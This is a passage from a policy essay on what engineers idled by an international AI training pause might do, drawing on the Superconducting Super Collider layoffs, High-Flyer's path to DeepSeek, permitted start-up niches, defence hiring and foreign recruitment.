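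Even trading firms would be exposed to a pause. Jane Street owns part of Anthropic and has invested $1 billion in CoreWeave, according to eFinancialCareers' *Jane Street's AI jobs have more going for them than $300k salaries*. Bloomberg attributes some of the firm's recent profit to the rising value of its stakes in private companies, and a pause would probably lower the value of its AI stakes. But trading firms often earn more when prices swing, and Jane Street would still want people who could use the $6 billion of computing it has already committed to buy from CoreWeave.

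If frontier companies gave up part of their fleets, chips could become cheap enough for a university or a small drug company to rent a cluster it could never have afforded before. But it would first need to find money for salaries, and a public research budget takes a year or more to change, while a company can dismiss people in a week. If internal moves fell to a quarter and outside hiring halved, the estimate would drop from 1,700 to fewer than 900, about a quarter of the idled staff.

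IFP's milder proposal would make such a collapse less likely. It would set thresholds for the riskiest automated AI research and, once companies passed them, use incentives to move computing and talent into inference, new applications and safety. Demand for engineers in those areas would then grow as the old work shrank.

### The Super Collider's staff

The United States laid off a large technical staff after Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993. The collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in a tunnel 87 kilometres around near Waxahachie, Texas. By the time it was cancelled, the country had spent about $2 billion and finished a fifth of the work. The laboratory then had 2,100 scientists, engineers, technicians and other staff, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994),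 and it sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 people between Thanksgiving and Christmas.

The government treated them fairly generously. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, lists 2,595 people eligible for severance, including 415 at three companies' magnet factories. They received 60 days' pay, a $15,000 allowance and continued insurance, which gave them time to look for work but did not provide new jobs. The expected cost was $78 million, or about $30,000 a person.

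The Super Collider's physicists found few jobs in their own field. The director of Fermilab, an accelerator laboratory near Chicago, said that 120 of its people would retire or leave within months, but he planned to hire only 18 of the Super Collider's 150 high-energy physicists. Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) reported that the last of the project's 190 physicists with doctorates left for a new job in June 1995, twenty months after the vote to cancel the project. The magazine *Science* estimated in October 1994 that about half of the physicists had found work outside physics, and Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) adds that some became financial analysts.

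Physics Today followed a few of them. Fred Gilman, once the laboratory's deputy director, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. By February 1994, Jim Dunlea, who had worked on a detector, was at the investment company Fidelity through a consulting firm whose president had been a physicist. He said one difficulty was "getting people to understand what you did and what skills you had." John McGill stayed to shut down the computers, and employers called him about his knowledge of networks. George Yost, a former leader of the detector project, taught himself the programming language Visual Basic and hoped for contract work.

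The estimate of one half covers only the physicists, who were fewer than one in ten of the staff. The engineers and technicians it leaves out probably had skills that more employers could use. AI engineers would also have less trouble than Dunlea explaining themselves, since trading firms already advertise for them by speciality. But they would find it harder to stay in their field, because a pause would stop frontier training in every country that joined it, while collider physicists could still apply to Fermilab or to CERN, the European laboratory in Geneva.

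Early in 1994 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, recommended keeping perhaps 100 well-chosen scientists and engineers at the site. It estimated that this would cost no more than $20 million to $30 million a year, at most 5% of what Congress had set aside for closing the project, and warned that the chance to do it would last only a few months. The Department of Energy and Texas collected dozens of ideas for using the site, but Texas cancelled the last serious one, a cancer treatment centre, in May 1995. CERN discovered the Higgs particle in 2012 with a less powerful machine. The American Physical Society's section for particle-beam specialists had 361 fewer members in 2013 than in 1993, though other changes over those twenty years must account for some of the decline.

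### How High-Flyer became DeepSeek

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer went the other way, from harmless work to the frontier. Liang Wenfeng co-founded it in 2015 to trade shares with the help of AI. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) recounts its history, based on an interview with him. The firm owned about 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, and in 2021 it spent a billion yuan on a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Acquaintances saw the purchases as a quirky hobby, according to Fortune (2025). Liang told 于 that "just a few cards would be enough" for purely quantitative investing, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do.

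The engineers had not designed the cluster for language models. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) explains that most neural networks in 2021 were small enough to fit on cheaper servers, so High-Flyer chose a design with 83% of the speed of Nvidia's standard system at 60% of the price per server. To make this work, the staff wrote their own software for combining results from many chips, storing data, scheduling jobs and recovering from faults. They had also left room for faster links between chips, and added them when language models became important. This work took much the same skills that a frontier company's infrastructure team needs.

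The cluster was already large enough to exceed the draft agreement's ceiling. It would have performed 10^24 operations in under eleven days with each chip running at half the speed that An and colleagues measured.

High-Flyer's trading business lost money in a turbulent Chinese stock market during this period and apologised to its investors, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund*. High-Flyer still kept its engineers and chips. It began hiring for language models at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and in May 2023 it named the new company DeepSeek and lent it some staff. By then High-Flyer had nearly 100 AI engineers, KrASIA reports. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 nineteen months later, in December 2024.

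Few of the people who built DeepSeek's models had trained a frontier model before, and the company preferred recent graduates. A headhunter told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, whose article KrASIA translated, that DeepSeek often rejected people with more than eight years' experience. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, conceded to his interviewer, Yu, that a company with short-term goals should hire experienced people, but he thought ability and creativity mattered more in the long run. He was recruiting graduates at the time, so he had reason to praise them. Still, DeepSeek's results make it hard to argue that a country needs idled engineers from OpenAI or Google to reach the frontier, at least while the frontier companies' methods are partly public. Liang expected others to catch up because language models were based on published papers and code. A ban on publishing new methods would gradually make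 those papers and code less useful.

High-Flyer's first cluster was not enough for all of DeepSeek's later work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 newer Nvidia H800 chips. But High-Flyer, a hedge fund, had given DeepSeek money, somewhere to practise, and a team that knew how to run a large cluster.

A pause would make a repeat harder, because inspectors at a trading firm's data centre could notice if its chips switched from training market models to training on text. Inspectors would find it harder to detect a change in the staff's work, since engineers could read about language models in the evenings and change projects within a week. If the host government then expelled the inspectors, it would already have a large cluster and a team used to running it.

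## What could they build in start-ups that a pause still allows?

Engineers who don't want to work in trading or advertising could found a company instead. Investors were funding such founders generously in 2026, even without a pause. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former head of science, founded Warp Sciences to build an automated American laboratory for drug chemistry that companies now outsource to China. Investors valued it at $865 million, according to *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that an OpenAI researcher was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company that had no name or product.

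The draft agreement encourages drug discovery, so both companies could probably carry on during a pause. Mirendil probably could not, because its two founders, who left Anthropic after barely a year, raised money to sell self-improving AI research, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026). Ineffable Intelligence, which investors value at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for its game-playing systems, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

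Emulate is harder to classify. Its founders worked on Genie, Google DeepMind's world model, and were seeking up to $700 million in September, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). A world model learns to simulate how an environment responds to actions. A company could sell one to makers of video games or warehouse robots, which looks permitted, or train general-purpose AI in it.

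### The permitted niches

The draft leaves start-ups at least five kinds of work, each of which borders on something it restricts.

| Niche | Room under the draft | Nearest restriction | Likely customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products built on existing models | Free use of the models; further training up to 10^23 operations | Methods that make a general model more capable | Businesses, consumers |
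| Scientific and industrial models | Encouraged; exemptions from the ceiling are possible | Methods that would also improve general models | Drug, chemical and car companies |
| Small models | No oversight below 10^22 operations; approved methods up to 10^24 | New training methods | Phone makers, firms that keep their data in-house |
| Evaluation and security | Testing a model needs no training; exemptions for safety evaluations | Safety techniques that also raise ability | AI companies, governments |
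| Verification tools | States must support their development | More efficient AI chips | Governments, inspectors |

These borders are vague even within the draft. Scher and colleagues count data curation and data generation among the methods for creating frontier models, which would threaten companies that sell training material for general-purpose models. Their definition excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. But in their commentary on Article VIII, which restricts research, they say a prohibition would also need to cover advances in inference algorithms. A start-up selling software that makes an existing model check its own work would be safe under the definition but at risk under the commentary.

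Some pacing proposals would deliberately enlarge the permitted niches. IFP proposes a shift of staff and computing at AI companies, and wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, to write guidelines for it in advance so that the companies stay commercially viable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its chips used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. A start-up that rents access to a model would then probably pay less for it. A full pause would free even more chips, though customers might not want that many if the models hardly improved.

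Verification has the most room to grow. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technology for checking how others use their AI chips. They are trying to build meters that infer what kind of work a data centre is doing from its power draw, and systems that rerun a small sample of declared work to see whether the results match. Another idea is an AI inspector that reads a company's secrets, reports only whether the company broke the agreement, and then wipes its own memory. Infrastructure engineers who have kept large training runs going would know what such runs look like from outside. If the field grew tenfold, it would employ 450 more people, or about one in seven of the 3,300 a pause might leave idle.

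But these companies would have few customers besides governments. IFP concedes that the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. It recommends a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy, with small-business grants and prizes. A team gets prize money only after it solves the problem, but a single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. IFP therefore also proposes a larger contest that would give teams a budget and a small cluster. The teams would make mock agreements with each other and win money for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating.

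### What founders and investors would want

The American and Chinese inspectors who reviewed a start-up's larger training runs could not take data away, but a founder might still worry about what they remembered. Either country could refuse a run. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately lower a threshold or widen the definition of restricted research for thirty days, or longer if both governments agreed. Investors would presumably want a higher return for these risks, or would choose companies that never train large models.

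A company with a more efficient method could sell a better general model than competitors held to the same limit. Founders would therefore have a reason to work as close to restricted research as possible and to describe general methods as tools for medicine or robotics. Many might believe that description, since a method developed for one purpose is often useful for others.

### How lawful work wears down the cap

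If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after *t* years a run at the ceiling would match a run of 10^24 × 3^*t* operations using the methods available at the start. To hold models at their original level of ability, governments would have to lower the ceiling by a factor of 3^*t*.

| Years after the start | Worth of a run at the 10^24 ceiling | Ceiling that would hold ability constant |
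|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

The gain is ninefold after two years. If the ceiling were lowered to match the gain, the largest run allowed by the fifth year would be one that sixteen H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, could finish in about three days.

The threefold rate is at the low end of the estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which range from 3 to 60 times a year. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. At threefold a year, a legal run would match a model of that size in a little over four years; at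 sixtyfold, in less than fourteen months.

Progress would probably slow under a pause, because all these estimates come from years when research staff and computing budgets were growing. Still, better methods can make a large difference within months. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, while a Llama model from the same year used 30.8 million on superior chips and was no better. The paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

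A limit on results would not weaken in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A developer with a more efficient method would reach such a limit sooner but could not lawfully go past it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures but listed drawbacks to a loss limit. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit would also do nothing about a hidden cluster, which could do more harm with every gain in efficiency.

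### How much computing a new method needs

If inventing better methods took thousands of chips, inspectors could control the research by controlling the chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested whether it takes that many. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, used the original papers to work out how much computing it had taken to develop each of 36 methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that about half needed fewer than eight H100s. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/250 of the level at which the draft's oversight begins. They ran on one machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the power of a single H100.

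A quarter of the methods needed almost no operations in total, because they do the same mathematics faster and a short trial is enough to test them. Some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips, needed the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

The count covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of showing that a method works at scale. It also weights every method equally, although a few may account for most of the progress. Among methods that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5 times a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the typical new method would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. Barnett adds that researchers with few chips would probably learn to use them more carefully.

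*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to think that limits on computing would slow research. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models to see what each contributed. Even with other papers' estimates for methods they did not test, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one. For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, they extrapolated a gain of about 350 times.

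The transformer supports both papers because inventing it took little computing power, but most of its benefit came at scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing may make new methods harder to discover as well as to use.

That conclusion helps the draft less than it appears to. By the draft's figures for chip speed, eight H100s could complete a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations in under three weeks. A cluster that Scher considers effectively undetectable could therefore have achieved the paper's largest estimated gains. Those gains are also extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Showing that new methods work might require far larger runs, but nobody can conclude that from this evidence.

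*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past methods may also have favoured large scale because companies expected ever more chips. Under a cap, engineers would look for methods that work at or below it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines a related question, whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. Davidson thinks scale dependence would slow this only slightly, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. A cap without research restrictions would probably slow the erosion but not stop it.

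### Where to draw the line

The draft's clause on better training methods applies only to large gains in general-purpose AI. A broader version, *Article VIII* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not exempt research on applications. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under this version, an engineer who designed a network that was more efficient to run but no more capable would be doing restricted research.

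The case for breadth is that a new method can take very little computing. If inspectors can't find eight chips, the law has to discourage the people who would use them. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort were proportional to headcount, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 researchers at leading companies would carry on. That is about as many as the core group, though not necessarily the same people, and even a small number could matter.

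Broad rules are also easier to apply, because nobody can reliably judge in advance what a piece of research will lead to. Scher discusses requiring researchers to register their plans in advance to prevent accidental violations, but acknowledges that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation in 2017, so an examiner could have approved it as a narrow language tool. Similarly, the techniques Ineffable Intelligence wants to use for superintelligence first became well known for playing board games. Early experiments would not help an examiner either if a method's benefit appears only at scale.

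The case against broad restrictions is that they would close many of the start-ups where engineers could use their skills openly. Someone who could no longer lawfully improve a medical model would have more reason to go abroad, and Barnett warns that inspectors could not track researchers who moved to uncooperative states. Barnett would prefer narrow restrictions on general capabilities, to keep as many of AI's benefits as possible. But narrow rules could eliminate jobs later, because if lawful research kept improving efficiency, governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling on training. After four or five years, start-ups that trained their own models would have little left to train.

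The draft offers a partial solution by dividing restricted research into prohibited work and controlled work, which may continue under monitoring. Classifying more of this research as controlled rather than prohibited would keep more engineers in lawful jobs. They would report their results to the technical body, which could block publication of the most dangerous ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) supports the value of this secrecy, as it predicts that small developers will catch up with the frontier more slowly when companies keep their methods to themselves. But the engineers would still know the results and could take that knowledge with them if they left.

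## Would defence and intelligence agencies hire them?

A government could employ engineers itself to keep them from taking restricted results elsewhere. Current recruitment suggests that American agencies would hire a few hundred idled engineers in the first year of a pause, mostly for work other than training models. That would help few of the thousands who needed jobs. But a few hundred people are enough to train a frontier model, so a rival government would want to know who had been hired and what they were working on.

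### American agencies

The Defense Department's central AI office deploys AI systems across the armed forces. It oversees the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that combines intelligence and battlefield data for commanders. In December 2025, DefenseScoop (2025) described an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff from the office. A source in Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) said that contractor cuts on one of the office's data platforms reached 80% and turnover was close to 60%. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

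These vacancies do not guarantee jobs for idled engineers. The whole department hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years because of a hiring freeze and approved about 53,200 applications to resign, according to MeriTalk.

The government's main attempt to reverse the loss of technical staff is the US Tech Force, which recruits people early in their careers for two-year stints. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported a target of 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026. In May it had hired about 200 people, 10 of whom had started work. By mid-November about 500 had started, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). One official blamed lengthy onboarding. LawAI's *US Tech Force* suggests that Congress fund the posts directly and that the government match recruits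 to agencies, so agencies do not compete for the same candidates.

A military branch of the programme, War Force, opened in summer 2026. It recruits engineers with experience of deploying frontier AI and other software, and would place them with military units, according to OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. An infrastructure engineer could do this work well, but a pretraining researcher would spend two years away from their specialty and leave with weaker skills in training models.

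The Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories are a better match. Besides designing nuclear weapons, they run some of the world's largest scientific computers. In October 2025 the department announced a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Engineers there could lawfully train scientific models and practise keeping a very large cluster running. Contractors operate all but one of the laboratories, so most can pay more than the civil service.

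The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government networks, opened an AI Security Center in 2023. The NSA does not publish the center's headcount. During a pause, the center would probably need more people who understand how attackers steal or corrupt models, since stealing a model would be among the quickest ways around the agreement.

The Army's Detachment 201 has attracted more attention than its size warrants. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the reserve to serve in it, including Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI and now at Warp Sciences, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. The detachment gives the Army useful contacts, but its members advise for only about 120 hours a year, which is too little work for an idled engineer to live on.

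Many engineers could do defence work without joining an agency. Palantir and Anduril, which makes drones and military software, can offer company shares, and the frontier companies are themselves defence contractors. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that records The Intercept sued to obtain show a close relationship between the military and all four. A company facing a pause could move some of its training staff to these contracts, much as Google or Meta could move others to advertising.

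### Pay, clearance and citizenship

War Force advertised salaries of $125,776 to $197,200, and the top of that range is also the pay cap for most of the civil service. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than seven times that cap. Pay at frontier companies would fall during a pause, so trading firms would be a fairer comparison. Jane Street's base salary of $300,000, before any bonus, is still about $100,000 above the cap.

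| Employer | Size | Pay | Who can work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | About 500 in November 2026; goal of 1,000 | About $130,000–195,000 | War Force: citizens eligible for a Secret or Top Secret clearance |
| NSA | Not published | Government pay scales | Citizens with a top-secret clearance and a polygraph test |
| US national laboratories | Tens of thousands, in all fields | Mostly set by contractors | Citizens for most weapons work; many foreigners in open science |
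| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £65,000–145,000 | People who meet civil service nationality rules and pass vetting |
| AMIAD, France's defence AI agency | 300 planned by 2026 | – | Depends on the clearance a post needs |
| OpenAI, for comparison | About 4,000 in 2025 | Salary plus shares averaging $1.5 million | Anyone with the right to work |

In early 2025, the fastest 90% of American top-secret clearances took about eight months on average. That is a third of a two-year Tech Force stint and twice the four months' notice Finke would require before a state left an agreement. Some recruits can begin on an interim clearance, but an agency that wanted a team ready for a sudden end to the pause would have to vet the team well in advance.

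Citizenship rules out more people than pay does. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 37% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in the United States, and 38% in China. A first degree is a poor proxy for citizenship, because many researchers have since naturalised, but it allows a rough estimate. If four in five of the 3,300 idled engineers worked for American companies, and 37% of those were citizens, about 1,000 could apply for classified work. The other 1,600 or so would include many who depended on an employer for their visas. Defence agencies could do the least for these visa holders, who would be under the most pressure to leave the country.

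### China, Britain and France

China has fewer barriers between civilian and military AI. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government encourages companies and universities to share technology and staff with the armed forces. Seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, including Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology, have especially close ties to the arms industry. *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* (Fedasiuk and Weinstein, 2020) found that about three quarters of the graduates hired by state-owned defence companies came from these seven.

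An idled engineer from DeepSeek or Alibaba could therefore take a post at one of these universities and openly teach, publish on medical imaging and advise a missile manufacturer. Foreign inspectors would have trouble deciding whether to count that as military employment. China publishes no pay scales useful for comparison, and the number of frontier engineers who already do such work is unknown. The graduates whom Fedasiuk and Weinstein counted came from many fields, so their figures show how defence companies recruit but not how many AI specialists those companies could employ.

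In Britain, the most likely public employer is the AI Security Institute, a civilian body within the science ministry that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and works with the intelligence agencies. It already hires from the frontier companies, and a pause would make its work more important. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, recruits only British citizens and puts them through the highest level of vetting, which covers years of residence, finances and personal relationships. These requirements would exclude many of Google DeepMind's staff in London.

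France created AMIAD, its defence ministry's AI agency, in 2024 with an annual budget of about €300 million and put a former Google engineer, Bertrand Rondepierre, in charge. The agency has its own classified supercomputer, and the ministry has an agreement to use models from Mistral, the French AI company. France could therefore offer engineers military work on a large cluster at home. AMIAD plans to employ 300 people, far fewer than the American agencies but more than the 199 contributors listed for DeepSeek-V3.

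### Would the engineers accept?

The usual evidence that AI engineers would refuse defence work is Google's experience in 2018. Google had a contract to supply the Pentagon's Project Maven with software that would help analysts identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, Project Maven developed into today's Maven system, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

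The protesters were a small part of a very large company, and most of its employees did not work on AI. Google DeepMind provides a better indication. Nearly 200 people there, about 5% of the staff according to *Time*, signed a letter against military contracts in 2024. Some who agreed with the letter presumably did not sign because they feared their managers or expected it to have no effect.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows more clearly what AI workers object to. Anthropic, which was already supplying Claude for classified work, wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that emails released by a court show the two sides were fighting over these guardrails, not access to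 the model. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In September an appeals court upheld that decision two to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026). By then, the Pentagon's chief technology officer had confirmed that 90% of its classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic (*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Constantin, 2026).

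Employees of competing companies took Anthropic's side. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to insist on the same two limits. More than thirty, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court filing. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, resigned over her company's own agreement with the Pentagon. These people objected to particular uses of AI, and the open letter did not ask companies to stop working with the military.

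The few surveys suggest that many AI professionals do not object to all military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. These researchers overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military projects, especially logistics. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry and found that most were positive or neutral about projects funded by the Defense Department. Both surveys are more than five years old, neither asked people who had just lost their jobs, and the people who chose to respond may have unusually strong views.

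An agency that offered safety testing, network defence or verification would therefore probably find enough willing people. If only one in five of the roughly 1,000 eligible Americans accepted, it would have 200 staff, about as many as DeepSeek credited for V3. A government that wanted to restart training might find fewer, because some engineers who don't object to the armed forces would still object to breaking the agreement.

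### What a rival government would see

Suppose the Energy Department hired 200 former training staff to test existing models and help design inspections. They would try to hide small training runs of their own to learn what a concealed run looks like. The team would need specialists in data, algorithms and networks, preferably people who had worked together before. A government that wanted to shorten its breakout time would hire the same people and give them much the same work until it needed them to resume training.

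An inspector could check how many chips the group had and how much computation it used. But the two teams would differ mainly in what the government planned to do with them later, which it might not have decided yet. China would have reason to form a similar team in case the American one was a reserve, and the Chinese team would then seem to justify the American one. Both countries could end up better prepared to break the agreement without either intending to.

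Recent changes at the Pentagon would make such suspicions worse. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. That name would be awkward under an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, even though it marks no technical advance. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website names only two officials and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. Even when an agency openly employs AI engineers, outsiders can still know very little about who works where.

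Even officials who wanted to cooperate might struggle to provide a list of their AI staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that the Defense Department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills, DefenseScoop reported. According to GAO, the department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish, and as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. An agreement that relied on tracking former training staff would need better records than the Pentagon has kept.

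### Should an agreement exempt the military?

A military exemption could allow projects to exceed the limits on training and research, or it could exempt them from inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not include the first kind of exemption. It bans certain research by governments as well as companies, and its provision for larger training runs does not mention weapons. The technical body could in principle approve a military project as safe, though the council led by the United States and China could veto it.

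The draft is more accommodating about inspections. Sensitive data centres could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when inspectors do enter. Scher and colleagues accept that militaries may want no monitoring at all, but would still require proof that their chips were not doing dangerous AI work. They also warn that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if states saw the differences as unfair.

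Those who favour a full exemption argue that the major powers would not join without one. The Anthropic dispute supports this argument, since a government that rejected two restrictions from its own supplier is unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors in a military data centre. Barnett thinks states may refuse access to such sites and to classified research, and points out that this would be a problem even if nobody was cheating, because each side would still need to show that it was complying. An exemption would also create jobs for engineers who might otherwise go abroad.

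There are also legal precedents for exempting military work. The European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin notes, but it regulates products and services within a union of allies and does not depend on one army knowing what another is doing. Arms control offers a closer comparison. Under the standard inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a government may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarine reactors if it first makes arrangements with the inspectors. No state used this provision for about fifty years, and Australia's and Brazil's submarine plans are now testing whether inspectors can accept it without losing track of material that could go into a bomb.

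The case against a full exemption is that it would free the organisations best able to break the agreement. Armies and intelligence agencies have money, secure sites and staff who are used to secrecy. A language model trained to plan military operations would also need general abilities, such as reasoning and writing code, that the pause is meant to hold back. If the United States could legally train one, China would have little reason to stop, and the idled engineers would return to frontier training under military command. They would lose less know-how, but the exemption would end the pause in practice.

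Without an exemption, the armed forces would mainly give up new general-purpose models, and their rivals would give them up too. Armies could keep using existing models for translation, planning and intelligence analysis. They could also keep improving most systems that recognise vehicles in images or steer a drone, because these need far less than 10^24 operations to train. A government that expected new general-purpose models to decide the next war would still refuse the limits on training, whatever the inspectors promised. One that mostly feared exposing its secrets might accept them if the inspections were discreet enough.

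The United States and the Soviet Union made a bargain of that sort in the START treaties, which Barnett cites as evidence that rivals can accept invasive inspection of nuclear sites. Inspectors could count missiles and warheads without learning how the warheads worked, but an inspector checking whether a training method is on the approved list has to learn something about the method. For sensitive sites, Barnett suggests relying partly on satellite images, electricity supply and purchase records. These could reveal a large cluster but would reveal little about the staff.

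The Chemical Weapons Convention has a narrower exemption that negotiators could copy. A state may keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals to test masks and other protective equipment, but it must make most of what it needs at a single small facility that it declares and opens to inspectors. An AI agreement could let each major power keep one declared military laboratory for safety testing and defence, with limits on both its chips and its number of former frontier staff. The draft already provides for American and Chinese auditors embedded in high-risk organisations, and for interviews with researchers, who may have an official from their own country present.

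A staff limit would have to be low to be useful. A laboratory with 200 former training staff could have a complete team, but one with 30 would probably have to recruit and vet many more people before a large training run. The limit would also be easy to evade if engineers at Palantir or a Chinese university did not count towards it.

Governments could instead place many of the testing and verification jobs in the agreement's technical body, where Americans and Chinese would work side by side. Neither government could then easily keep the staff in reserve for its own use. But engineers who spent years designing inspections together would learn from one another how to train models, as the physicists from Glasgow and Moscow did with sapphire, and each could eventually take the other side's know-how home.

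## How would states outside the agreement recruit them?

A state outside the agreement could offer idled engineers the chance to keep training frontier models, which no employer inside the agreement could lawfully do. Governments that recruit foreign scientists today mostly offer money, laboratories and housing. China has the best-documented programmes, but in the draft by Scher and colleagues it would help lead the agreement. Its record is therefore much more useful for judging how well such recruitment works than for guessing which states would try it during a pause.

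### How a recruitment programme works

China launched its Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to bring academics, executives and entrepreneurs home from abroad. According to the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), education counsellors at Chinese embassies were supposed to list the Chinese-born researchers in their area, find out who was "inclined to return" and plan how to bring them back. Cities listed the skills they lacked and publicly committed to recruitment targets. Beijing promised 500 people in five years, and the inland city of Jinan promised 150 but could not meet its target.

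In December 2009 Shanghai tried to hire 115 finance specialists from New York, Toronto and Singapore, reportedly at salaries close to what they earned there. The financial crisis made recruiting easier, and a pause that put thousands of engineers out of work at once would probably do the same. Anecdotal evidence suggests that personal ties worked better than publicity, so a state that hired one respected engineer might soon hear from her former colleagues.

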